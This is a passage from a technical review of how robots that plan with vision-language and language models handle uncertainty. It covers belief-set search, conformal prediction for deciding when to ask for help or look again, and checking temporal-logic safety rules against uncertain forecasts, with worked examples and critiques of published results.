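The paper doesn't state the number of trials. The smallest numbers that fit all the percentages are 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials. If these are right, RoVLaP solved 27 of 38 tasks and hard grounding solved 9. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual percentages are rough, since one hard trial changes the success rate on hard tasks by 11 percentage points.

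On medium and hard tasks, the two systems produced a valid first plan equally often, so RoVLaP's advantage there arose after the first plan. RoVLaP remembers evidence from earlier images, while the hard grounder starts again from the VLM's latest answers. RoVLaP also replans less readily, calling the planner about twice per hard task, compared with ten times for the hard grounder. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't show how much conformant planning contributed.

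Azran and colleagues also excluded from the results every type of task on which the conformant planner tended to hang without returning a plan or an error. They did this for all methods, which keeps the comparison fair. But a robot whose planner hangs has failed its task, so RoVLaP's success rate on the full benchmark would probably be lower.

### Does more looking lead to the right plan?

Azran and colleagues' proof that repeated observations eventually lead to a valid plan has two steps. The first step adds up how far each predicate's probability is from the truth. If the total is below θ, the true state must be in the belief set. For example, if ten predicates each have a probability of 0.92 for their correct value, the total error is 0.8, so the true state has a probability of at least 0.2. At θ = 0.9, the states outside the set have a combined probability of at most 0.1, so the true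 state can't be among them.

The second step shows that the total error shrinks. It assumes "weak calibration", which means that on every observation of a visible predicate, the VLM's probability for the right answer exceeds that for the wrong one by at least γ. If there are n predicates and the robot can see the least visible one in a share ρ of its observations, the number of observations T is sufficient when

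T > (ln n − ln θ) / (ρ × ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))).

With 30 predicates, θ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the robot needs 18 observations.

This condition is much stronger than its name suggests. With γ = 0.2, the right answer always gets a probability of at least 0.60, so hard grounding would never be wrong about a visible predicate. The proof therefore doesn't cover mistakes such as the one about the book that seems to be in the gripper. A VLM that is right 95% of the time violates the condition, although Azran and colleagues write that the VLM only has to be persistently better than a random guess. A perfectly calibrated VLM also violates it if it ever gives an answer about a visible predicate a probability between 0 and 1, because one in five of its 80% answers, for example, should be wrong.

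A more realistic condition is that the VLM favours the right answer on average. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.80 to the right answer in three out of four observations, and to the wrong answer in the rest. Each observation then adds an average of about 0.69 to the log-odds of the right answer. If the errors are independent, the belief tends towards the truth, but after ten observations there is still a 2% chance that the wrong answer is ahead. If the book only looks held because of where the robot is standing, the errors are not independent, and more images from there strengthen the wrong belief.

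### Finding the most likely states

RoVLaP has to find the most likely states without listing billions of possible ones. Azran and Keren study this search in detail and call it Probability-Ranked Valid State Search (PRaVaSS). It returns a minimal belief set, the smallest set of permitted states whose total probability reaches θ.

Their worked example has three predicates with probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose these are "the carton is on the top shelf", "the carton is on the bottom shelf" and "the fridge is open". The carton must be on exactly one shelf, and θ is 0.8. If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, taking the most likely value of each predicate gives the state 011, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378.

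The program puts this state in a queue. It repeatedly takes out the state with the highest probability, keeps it if the rules allow it, and adds to the queue all new states that differ from it in one predicate. The probabilities of the four permitted states total 0.54, so the program divides each by 0.54 so that they sum to 1.

| Order | State | Probability before rules | Permitted? | Probability after rules | Running total |
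|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011 | 0.378 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 111 | 0.252 | No, carton on both shelves | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 001 | 0.162 | No, carton on neither shelf | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 101 | 0.108 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The search stops with the set {011, 101}. The carton may be on either shelf, but the fridge is open in both states.

The program has to pass through the impossible states. Moving the carton from one shelf to the other changes two predicates, and when only one has changed, the carton is on both shelves or on neither. If the program discarded those states without exploring their neighbours, it would never find 101.

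The order is correct because the search starts with the most likely value of every predicate. Changing a value never raises the state's probability, so no state outside the queue can be more likely than the best one in it.

Calculating the 0.54 can be slow when many rules overlap, so the program may instead divide by a larger number, such as 1, which understates every probability. The set may then include more states than necessary, but its true total probability under the belief is never below the reported total. In this example, dividing by 1 would give all four states a total of only 0.54, so the program would have to report that it couldn't reach 0.8.

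In the worst case, the number of states the search visits still grows exponentially with the number of predicates. At θ = 0.99, the search finished within ten seconds for 97% of 3,800 test images, compared with 76% for listing every state. The largest problems it solved had 34 predicates, compared with 24 for listing every state.

### Do belief sets improve plans?

In their planning tests, Azran and Keren use the largest set of most likely states for which a conformant planner finds a plan, rather than fixing θ in advance. With GPT-4.1, success rose from 16.7% with hard grounding to 32.6% on 1,200 images of stacked blocks, and from 70.7% to 80.0% on 600 images of groceries. A planner that knew the true state solved all of the block tasks and 95% of the grocery tasks.

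The full set of rules was essential, because with a weaker set the block result was 16.2%, no better than hard grounding. A simpler method that keeps both values of every doubtful predicate reached only 16.8%, even with the full rules.

The block figures contain an unexplained contradiction. Azran and Keren report that the most likely state was the true one in 79% of the block images. Planning from the true state always succeeded, so hard grounding should have solved at least 79% of the tasks, but it solved only 16.7%. In another breakdown in the paper, the most likely state is correct in only 200 of the 1,200 images, which would match the 16.7%. Until someone resolves this, the grocery result is the safer evidence.

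Results were mixed across five open models. Success on the groceries rose from 33.7% to 65.3% for Qwen3-VL-8B but stayed at about 10% for the two smallest models, because their probabilities contained too little information to narrow down the states. Belief sets seem to help most when the VLM is often wrong but its probabilities still indicate where the errors are.

Another test used 115 simulated household tasks in which some facts were hidden and had a probability of 0.5. Belief sets solved 93.0% of the tasks and hard grounding solved 72.2%. After the program revealed one relevant hidden fact, the rates were 96.5% and 80.0%. The search for the largest workable set took more than two and a half minutes per task on average, which is too slow for a robot in a busy corridor. Keeping both values of doubtful predicates took less than half as long and solved 90.4% before the fact was revealed.

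### Why θ is not a coverage guarantee

At θ = 0.9, the sets for the grocery images had an average total probability of 0.91, but only 78% of them contained the true state. The maximum gap of 0.11 between total probability and coverage comes from a later run with GPT-4.1, in which coverage was 81%. Weaker models did worse; with the small Gemma 4 E2B, only 44% of the block sets contained the true state at θ = 0.9.

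The total depends on the model's own probabilities and on the assumption of independence. A conformal threshold for whole states would correct for errors in both. Azran and Keren use labelled images to calibrate individual predicates, not whole states, and they state that θ does not certify coverage.

Reaching 90% real coverage on the groceries would have required much larger sets. The average set had 64 states at θ = 0.95, with 85% coverage, and 248 states at θ = 0.99, with 96% coverage. It is harder to find one plan that works from every state in a larger set.

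Conformal calibration for a fixed threshold wouldn't guarantee coverage with the adaptive search, because the search chooses the size of the set after checking which sizes have a plan. RoVLaP also builds a new set each time it replans. If it builds five sets with 90% coverage each, the chance that at least one misses the true state could be as high as 50%.

A plan can succeed even if the belief set misses the true state. The most likely state was fully correct in only 28% of the grocery images, yet plans based on it worked in 70.7%. An error about an item that the plan doesn't involve usually does no harm.

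### Looking before acting

A conformant plan has no branches that depend on what the robot sees. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) adds sensing actions instead. A neural network estimates probabilities for predicates that describe relations between objects on a table, such as on(cup,box). The planner treats a predicate as true if its probability is above 0.7 and as false if it is below 0.3. If a predicate between these thresholds matters for the plan, the robot moves the camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then estimates the probabilities again. After at most two such attempts, it plans with the predicates it considers certain.

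Wu and Yu used 10,047 simulated scenes and report an F1 score of 0.68 for the predicates. F1 combines precision, the share of predicates labelled true that are true, with recall, the share of true predicates that the network finds. Their overall precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.65 would give an F1 of 0.61, not 0.68. The scene counts in the evaluation add up to the whole dataset, so the evaluation apparently includes training scenes.

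Despite this modest score, the robot completed 90.7% of 150 simulated stacking tasks. Most of the evaluated predicates don't matter for stacking, since about 87% describe which objects are close together or to the left of one another. The robot mainly needs to know which objects are clear, and when the network labelled an object clear, it was right 95% of the time. F1 also does not count predicates correctly labelled false, and most predicates are false. Accuracy, which does count them, was 88%.

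Sensing explains only part of the success. In a similar test with five household objects, the robot succeeded in 88% of trials with sensing and 78% without. The results are also noisy. Two of the comparison systems are both described as a classical planner that knows the true state, but one scored 94% and the other 86%.

DESPOT, an approximate POMDP solver, completed 80% of the 150 stacking tasks. Wu and Yu attribute its lower score partly to POMDPs reasoning about raw pixels. But a POMDP can also use symbolic states and take a VLM's answers as observations, so the result is evidence against only one way of setting up a POMDP.

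The theory in the paper needs several corrections. Wu and Yu calculate the probability of at least one wrong predicate as

1 − (1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂) × … × (1 − uₙ),

where uᵢ is the probability that predicate i is wrong. This is correct for independent errors, but they add that it is an upper bound when errors depend on each other. It isn't, because the true figure is higher when errors never coincide. The bound that always holds is the Bonferroni sum of the individual error probabilities. A robot that relies on the product may stop looking too early.

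Wu and Yu also give a formula for how many sensing actions the robot needs, assuming that each one removes a fixed share of the uncertainty. In 20 simulated episodes, that share was about 29%. The formula adds the calibration error to the uncertainty that the planner will accept, so it gives fewer sensing actions for a worse-calibrated network, although Wu and Yu claim that such a network needs more. The assumption of a fixed share also fails for a crate behind a panel, where another image from the same side removes almost no uncertainty.

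Their formula for the best confidence cut-off has a similar problem. With their fitted value, it gives 1/4.73 ≈ 0.21, not the 0.73 they report. Their trials therefore support the cut-off of 0.7, but the theory does not.

### Guessing where hidden objects are

Looking closer only helps if the robot knows where to look. RoVLaP gives a hidden predicate a probability of 0.5 if it has no earlier evidence, so it doesn't use common knowledge, such as that a toaster is more likely to be in the kitchen than the bathroom. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) get this knowledge from a large language model. Their system, CoCo-TAMP, asks the model a multiple-choice question about the object's location and turns its scores for the answers into probabilities, first for rooms and then for surfaces within a room.

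After that, Bayes' rule takes over. Suppose the language model gives an apple a probability of 0.70 for the kitchen and 0.30 for the living room. The robot sees half of the kitchen surfaces and finds no apple. With the system's assumed detection error rates of 1%, this result has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 if the apple is in the kitchen and 0.995 if it isn't. The kitchen's probability becomes

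(0.70 × 0.505) / (0.70 × 0.505 + 0.30 × 0.995) ≈ 0.54.

If the robot had seen 90% of the surfaces, the probability would have dropped to 0.20. Failing to see an object is therefore stronger evidence that it isn't there when the robot has seen more of the surfaces.

CoCo-TAMP also uses the locations of other objects to estimate where an object is. It compares language-model descriptions of what two objects are for and gives the pair a similarity score. With a score of 0.6 and two rooms, it assumes that the objects share a room with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the robot finds a banana in the kitchen, the probability that the apple is there too rises from 0.54 to about 0.82. The language model can disable this rule for objects such as light switches, which are spread around the house.

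The planner receives these probabilities as action costs. Looking for an object in a place has a cost of 1 divided by the probability that the object is there, so the cost is 1.25 for a place with probability 0.8 and 5 for one with probability 0.2. An ordinary planner can then favour more likely places without solving a full POMDP, and it replans with the updated belief if the search fails.

In simulated homes, CoCo-TAMP reduced planning and execution time by 62.7% on average compared with a version that had neither kind of prior knowledge. On a real robot that had to find and move an apple, the time fell from 365 to 100 seconds. Clues from other objects alone reduced it to 112 seconds. The robot test covered only one task, with two rooms and three surfaces. The simulated homes came from a dataset in which objects are where people would expect them, which favours the method.

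Kim and colleagues also placed objects at random, so common sense was misleading. The versions that used Bayes' rule still finished every task. When the language model updated the belief by itself, the robot failed in three of five runs, each time exceeding the limit of 100 replans.

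## When should a robot ask for help or look again?

A robot can search a kitchen for an apple, but if a person says "Put the Coke in the drawer" and there are two drawers, the robot has to ask which one they meant, because no camera image shows that. Asking about everything would save the person no work. If the robot asks only when a language model's confidence is low, calibration errors can make it ask too often or too rarely. Conformal prediction lets developers choose how often the robot should end up with the right plan, and the robot then asks as many questions as it needs to reach that rate.

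### KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice test

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a large language model. The model receives the instruction and a text description of the objects in view, and proposes four different next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels the options A to E. It then prompts the model for the letter of the correct option and reads the probability of each letter.

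The prediction set contains every option whose score meets a conformal threshold computed from 400 labelled scenarios. Suppose the instruction is to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.48 and the metal one 0.41. If the threshold is 0.30, both are in the set and the robot asks which bowl the person means. If only one option is in the set, the robot carries it out without asking.

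Scoring letters rather than whole sentences matters because a sentence becomes less probable as it gets longer, whatever it means. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, the robot asked a question in 100% of tasks with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", compared with 79% when they scored letters.

Even when the set contains the right action, the robot still has to pick it. KnowNo leaves the choice to a person, who selects the right option or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain it. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the set misses the right option. Coverage of 85% then gives a plan success rate of at least 85% across all tasks, whether or not the robot asks for help.

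### One score for a whole task

Most tasks take several steps, and the steps are not exchangeable, since each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example. Its confidence in the correct sequence of actions is the lowest probability it gives to the correct action at any step:

confidence in sequence = min over steps t of P(correct action at step t).

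If the correct actions in a three-step tray delivery have probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45, the task's confidence is 0.45 and its nonconformity score is 0.55. The developers rank the tasks' nonconformity scores and choose the threshold in the usual way.

Suppose the threshold is 0.62, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.38. A sequence is scored by its least probable action, so it passes exactly when each of its actions would pass the same threshold alone. The robot can therefore build its sets one step at a time, without knowing what comes later, and the probability that every set contains the correct action is still at least the chosen coverage. This method applies the single score used for scenes with many predicates to steps instead. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, it doesn't require the developers to fix the number of steps in advance.

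The guarantee holds even though the calibration tasks contain only correct actions and a robot that has made a mistake may face scenes unlike any of them. As long as each set contains the correct action, either the robot takes it because it is the only option or the person selects it, so the task stays on the correct sequence. The robot can leave that sequence only after a set omits the correct action, and the calibration already accounts for such omissions. This reasoning applies only if the robot asks for help whenever the set has more than one option.

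Some instructions have several correct answers. If a person asks for "something to drink", any of three drinks may be acceptable. In such cases, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability. In a multi-step task, the proof holds only if the person chooses the highest-ranked acceptable option.

As with predicates, one difficult step can lower the threshold for all the others, so the robot also asks more often at easy steps. Labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours, compared with an hour and a half for single-step ones.

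### What the guarantee left out in the kitchen

Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo on real robots with PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023. Current models would need less help, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they still show clearly what the guarantee covers.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question | Correct plan without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
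| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 41% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 62% |

In the sorting test, an arm had to separate three items by a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. It met its target over 50 trials by asking for help at 58% of steps. In the kitchen, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects. Its plans succeeded 87% of the time, which met the target, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. Its movement skills worked about 86% of the time, so failed movements explain nearly all of the gap (0.87 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75).

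The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the skills work and that the text describes the scene correctly. If a detector misses the crate in the bay, a set containing only "enter the bay" may be right for the description but wrong for the real scene. Developers could account for such errors by labelling each calibration scenario with the right action for the real scene, but Ren and colleagues left perception and skill errors to future work. Human mistakes would also lower the success rate, by up to about three percentage points if the robot asks questions in 67% of tasks and the person answers one in twenty wrongly.

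The target also doesn't apply to the tasks that the robot handles alone. In the kitchen, the robot asked no question in 33% of tasks and had a wrong plan in 13% of all tasks. If all the wrong plans were in tasks without a question, 39% of those tasks went wrong. The true share is probably lower, since sets with several options can also leave out the correct one, but it can't be calculated from the published figures. In one example, the robot was told to put "the soda" in "the drawer", with two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it. The set contained only one option, which was to put the Coke in the top drawer. That was what the person wanted, so the trial counted as a success, although the robot should have asked.

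A robot asks for help more often when its language model is weaker. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards the answer options D and E. In a test without the robot, KnowNo still got 87% of plans correct with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### Is the image unclear, or the plan bad?

A robot should not respond to a blurred image by asking a question. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) use separate uncertainty scores for perception and decisions, so that the robot can respond to each problem differently. They test this on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small vision-language model that takes an image of a street scene and generates a short driving plan.

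To compute the perception score, a classifier attached to the VLM's image encoder assigns probabilities to object types. If it gives 0.80 to "stop sign" and 0.15 to "car", the highest threshold at which the prediction set contains only "stop sign" is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The perception score is the share of calibration objects whose nonconformity score is below 0.85. Bhatt and colleagues call it an uncertainty score, but a high value means low uncertainty. The calibration data are 3,000 objects in 542 images from a driving simulator.

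The decision score is based on the probability that the VLM assigns to "yes" when asked whether its own plan obeys ten traffic rules. The software converts this probability in the same way, using 400 simulated scenes. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, such as "always wait when there is a pedestrian". A program called a model checker tests the calibration plans against the rules, so nobody has to label the plans by hand.

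While driving, the robot takes a new image if the perception score is below 0.7. It can turn the camera, switch to another one or wait a moment. If the decision score is below 0.7, it does not carry out the plan. The remedy for bad plans, further training, takes place before deployment. The software discards unclear simulated images, lets the VLM write plans for the rest, and trains it on the plans that pass the model checker. Results on 50 real scenes were as follows:

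| System | Perception score | Decision score | Probability of obeying all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one image | 0.842 | 0.279 | not reported |
| Original model, new images when needed | 0.936 | 0.306 | 0.316 |
| Trained on all passing plans, new images when needed | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.933 |
| Trained on passing plans from clear images, new images when needed | 0.936 | 0.955 | 0.959 |

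Nearly all of the improvement came from training on plans that pass the checker. Using the perception score to choose the training images added 2.6 percentage points.

The table also partly tests whether the perception and decision scores are separate. If they were, new images would change only the perception score, and training would change only the decision score. Training left the perception score at 0.936, but it couldn't have done otherwise because it changed only the part of the model that writes text. New images also raised the decision score, from 0.279 to 0.306. A low decision score can therefore result from a bad plan or a bad image, and the score alone doesn't show which. It makes sense to improve the image first and suspect the plan only if the decision score stays low. A full test would blur the images while keeping the tasks fixed, then make the tasks harder while keeping the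 images fixed.

Objects that the detector misses are a bigger problem for the separation. If it misses a pedestrian behind a van, the pedestrian gets no class probabilities, and the perception score can still be high for every object in the list. If the model checker uses the same list, a plan that ignores the pedestrian also passes. The half-hidden crate in the bay could be left out of both scores in the same way.

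Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the probability of being right when the threshold depends on the new image, so the scores are not the guaranteed lower bounds that Bhatt and colleagues describe. Suppose a two-class classifier is right half the time, whatever its confidence, and that confidence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Its nonconformity scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the perception score equals the confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, the supposed lower bound is 0.9, but the real probability is 0.5. Taking new images until one passes makes the problem worse, because it favours images that score well by luck.

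The scores can still be useful as warnings. Four of the 50 plans broke a rule, and all four had decision scores below 0.7, so the robot would have blocked them. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many good plans it would also have blocked. Even if it blocked none, the remaining 46 plans are too few to rule out a violation rate of about 6% among the plans it lets through. In simulation, raising both thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the probability of obeying the rules from 0.857 to 0.981, but also increased the average number of new images per scene from 0.3 to 3.6.

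### Acting, asking or learning

HERACLEs, which Jun Wang and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023), extends help-seeking to missions with several subtasks in a required order. A temporal-logic formula sets the order, and each subtask is an ordinary sentence, such as "bring the tray to the bay". A symbolic planner picks the next subtask, and a language model picks the actions for it. The calibration covers the language model's choice of actions over the whole mission. If a prediction set contains several actions, the robot can request a different subtask from the symbolic planner before it asks a person for help. In the experiments, missions succeeded at the rates users had specified. As with KnowNo, this covers only the choice of actions, so the robot can still fail while carrying them out, for example by dropping the tray.

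Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, bring the robot's skills into the options themselves. A learned controller proposes ten possible movements, a neural world model predicts the images that each would lead to, and a VLM describes the predicted results in words. The VLM then judges which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction calibrates these judgements, again with one score per task. The robot has three responses:

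- **One movement in the set:** it carries out the movement.
- **More than one option:** it asks the person what they meant.
- **Only "none of the above":** it asks a person to correct its movement by remote control, and later trains on the corrections.

A VLM tends to choose a movement even when none is suitable. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the person might want before it judges the movements:

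P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction), summed over the possible intentions.

Suppose a person wants a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten movements end at the right-hand hole. If the VLM assigns a 10% probability to the person being left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 10%. Asking the VLM directly might have produced a probability close to zero.

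Yuan and colleagues also changed the score for instructions with several correct answers. KnowNo uses the probability of the most likely acceptable option, so its prediction set should contain at least one acceptable option. Yuan and colleagues use the probability of the least likely one, so their set should contain all of them. If two bins are acceptable, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, KnowNo calibrates on 0.6 and the newer method on 0.3. The newer method is safer if the person has a preference they didn't mention, but it makes the robot ask needless questions if either bin is fine.

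The system was calibrated on 80 tasks with a coverage target of 85% and tested on a real arm that puts a cup into one of two bins. The test had 20 trials with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones.

| System | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 35% | 35% |
| VLM chooses, no calibration | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated sets with questions | 85% | 65% |
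| After training on corrections | 90% | 80% |

Each 15-point gain in the last column amounts to three trials, so the order of the systems is more reliable than the size of the differences. People had to step in for 6% of the robot's time steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will. Each question is counted as a single step, which probably understates the interruption.

Unlike KnowNo's options, these reflect what the controller can do, but the guarantee now assumes that the predicted images match what will happen and that the descriptions are correct. If the world model predicts that the tray will stay upright and the real tray tips over, an accurate description of the prediction will still be wrong about the outcome. Success fell short of 85% in a block-insertion task and in simulation, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

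### Three uses in navigation

In navigation, one wrong turn affects everything a robot sees afterwards. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) studies simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through scanned buildings. *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) and *CovNav* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) study robots that search an unfamiliar home for an object such as a bed. Of the three methods, only ENCP uses its prediction sets to ask for help.

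| System | Calibrated quantity | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCP | Worst step on a whole route | Set larger than a chosen limit | Ask for the next move |
| CPNav | Lowest score on a successful path | Empty set | Turn back and try another branch |
| CovNav | Yes-no answers about pairs of objects | Both answers or neither | Let the same model reason for longer |

ENCP follows KnowNo in using one score per route, but it loosens the threshold where the navigation model is unsure. In its simplest form, a move with probability p stays in the set if

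(1 − p)/(2 − p_max) ≤ q,

where p_max is the probability of the model's favourite move and q is the calibrated threshold. With q = 0.45, a move needs a probability of at least 0.53 when p_max is 0.95, but only 0.28 when p_max is 0.40.

Feliren and colleagues calibrated on buildings that the navigation models had seen in training and tested on new ones. For the DUET model with a 90% target, calibrating on separate steps covered 85.4% of the correct moves. ENCP covered 96.5%, but its sets averaged 6.7 moves instead of 2.6. The guarantee is stricter because it applies to whole routes. In the new buildings, whole-route coverage missed its target for five of the six combinations of model and dataset. When the calibration and test routes came from the same pool, it was almost exactly on target.

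Set size was still a good signal for asking. DUET reached its destination on 71.2% of routes without help:

| DUET asks when the set has | Steps with a question | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The helper was a program that had the whole map and never made a mistake. With a limit of eight, the robot doesn't ask for help when the set contains five moves. It takes the one it rates highest, and the right move may be one of the other four. KnowNo's inference from coverage to success then no longer holds, so these success rates are measured, not guaranteed. Developers have to choose the limit by weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a wrong turn.

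A robot using CPNav never asks a person for help. A VLM scores the directions in which the robot could drive, and calibration uses the lowest score along a path that reached the goal. If there are several such paths, it uses the one whose lowest score is highest. With 500 simulated searches and a target of 70%, calibration produces a rule that keeps a set of all directions scoring at least 0.06. The robot drives in the highest-scoring direction it hasn't tried, however many others are in the set. If the set is empty, it turns back.

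In simulated homes, the success rate rose from 81.0% to 86.0% on one dataset and from 68.5% to 77.0% on another, compared with following the highest score without calibration. On a small real robot, it rose from 16 to 20 successes in 24 trials, which could easily be due to chance. A cut-off of 0.06 doesn't change which direction has the highest score, so its benefit must come from making the robot give up on poor branches sooner. Chen and colleagues didn't test other cut-offs, and one picked by hand might work as well. The rule is guaranteed to keep a successful path available in at least 70% of searches, if one exists. Reaching the goal also requires reliable driving and enough time to try every remaining branch.

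CovNav uses prediction sets to decide when a language model should reason for longer. For example, when the robot sees a sofa while looking for a bed, it uses a small onboard model, Qwen3-8B, to estimate whether a bed is likely to be nearby. If the prediction set contains exactly one answer, the robot uses the fast result, which takes 0.18 seconds. Otherwise, the same model writes out its reasoning before answering, which takes 2.4 seconds. In 100 searches in one set of homes, the robot succeeded in 51.5% with fast answers only, 64.2% with slow answers only and 62.8% with CovNav, which used slow reasoning for 12.4% of queries.

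The conformal guarantee contributes little to this result. Wu and colleagues set α to 0.5, which guarantees the right answer to a yes-no question only half the time, as a coin flip would. In effect, the robot reasons for longer whenever the model's preferred answer falls below a confidence cut-off, rather than when both answers are plausible, which is the usual explanation. Because the two answers' probabilities add up to 1, a given threshold can produce sets with both answers or empty sets, but not a mixture of the two. Raising α makes the threshold stricter, which removes sets with both answers and creates empty ones. The share of queries with slow reasoning rose from 8.2% at α = 0.2 to 12.4% at 0.5, so the switches to slow reasoning at 0.5 must come from empty sets. An ordinary fixed cut-off with a similar switching rate, 10.1%, succeeded in 60.9% of the same searches, about two fewer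 searches than CovNav.

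## How can a robot check task rules against uncertain maps and forecasts?

A robot can pick the right route and still pass too close to someone. A rule such as "always keep 0.3 m from people" applies to the whole trip, so when planning, the robot has to check the rule against forecasts of where people will walk and a map that may be wrong.

Temporal logic expresses such rules with a few operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. The tray robot could have the rule "always keep 0.3 m from people, and eventually in(tray,bay)". Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals only with true-or-false statements and their order in time. Signal temporal logic also handles measured quantities and deadlines, such as a distance in metres or "within 60 seconds".

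### The margin by which a rule holds

Under a rule to stay at least 0.3 m from people, a robot that passes someone at 0.31 m gets the same true-or-false result as one that passes at 3 m. Robustness measures the margin, and is positive when the rule holds and negative when the robot breaks it. At a single moment, the robustness of the distance rule is the distance minus 0.3 m. For "always", it is the smallest such value over time, and for "eventually", the largest. For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two values. Developers have to put both values on a common scale first, because a distance in metres cannot be compared with a time in seconds.

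Suppose the robot forecasts that its distance from a person will be 1.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.0 m at the next four moments. The smallest is 0.9 m, so the forecast robustness is 0.6 m. But the person may not follow the forecast. Suppose calibration shows that, with 90% probability, the person stays within 0.4 m of the forecast position at all four moments. The true distance is then at most 0.4 m shorter than the forecast one, which leaves a margin of

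0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 m.

The rule therefore holds with a probability of at least 90%.

With a closest forecast distance of 0.6 m, the same sum gives −0.1 m. The robot might still keep the rule, because the person could be 1.0 m away. The right verdict is therefore "undecided", and the robot can slow down or choose a wider path. To predict a violation with the same confidence, the forecast distance plus 0.4 m would have to be below 0.3 m. This is impossible because a distance can't be negative, so a monitor using this forecaster can confirm that the robot will keep the rule but never that it will break it.

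The calculation also assumes that the robot will be exactly where it plans to be. If its position may be off by up to 0.1 m, the margin shrinks to 0.1 m. If this bound on position error has 95% coverage, both bounds hold with a probability of at least 85%.

### Regions around a forecast path

The 0.4 m bound can come from conformal prediction. Developers record how people walk, run the forecasting program on the start of each recording, and measure how far the real path is from the forecast. Lindemann and colleagues, who used conformal prediction in 2023 to plan among moving agents, give this prediction error as a typical nonconformity score. The threshold on this score becomes the radius of a disc around each forecast position.

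A path has many positions, and the rule must hold at all of them. Suppose a program forecasts a person's position once a second for ten seconds and slightly misjudges the walking speed. If the speed error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the position error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m after one second and 0.5 m after ten. With plenty of calibration data, four ways of setting the discs give these results:

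| Method, 90% target | Radius at 1 s | Radius at 10 s | Fewest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% bound at each step | 0.08 m | 0.82 m | 9 |
| Separate bounds with Bonferroni correction | 0.13 m | 1.29 m | 99 |
| One bound on the largest error | 0.82 m | 0.82 m | 9 |
| One bound on the largest scaled error | 0.08 m | 0.82 m | 9 |

Separate 90% bounds give no guarantee about the whole path. They work here only because a single speed error causes all ten position errors. If the errors were independent, all ten discs would contain the person only 35% of the time. The Bonferroni correction works in both cases but makes the discs wider.

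A bound on the largest error treats each recorded path as one calibration example, but it applies the same radius at every step, so the large errors at ten seconds make the radius too large at one second, when the forecast is still accurate. Developers can fix this by choosing a typical error for each step before calibration, such as 0.05 m for the first and 0.5 m for the tenth. They divide each error by the typical error for its step, calibrate a bound on the largest ratio in each path, and multiply that bound by each step's typical error to get the step's radius. If errors at different steps were independent, the scaled method would need a radius of 1.28 m at ten seconds, almost as large as the radius from a Bonferroni correction.

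Long horizons widen the regions because the forecast gets worse and has more steps at which it can fail. At 20 seconds, the Bonferroni radius is 2.81 m and the method needs at least 199 recordings. A robot that must keep 0.3 m away from people would then have to stay 3.1 m from their forecast positions, and no path through a corridor allows that. Robots therefore tend to plan a few seconds ahead and update the forecast as they move. Each new forecast is another chance for a person to leave the region, so a guarantee for a whole trip needs a score that covers every forecast made during a calibration trip. The guarantee also requires that people walk as they did in the recordings, which they may not do once they react to the robot.

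Developers can instead calibrate the margin directly, using the forecast robustness minus the true robustness in each recording as the score. If a person walks 0.4 m further from the robot than expected, the error adds nothing to the bound, though it would enlarge a disc in every direction. The result is usually less cautious, but it applies only to the rule and the kinds of routes in the calibration data.

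### When a person might turn either way

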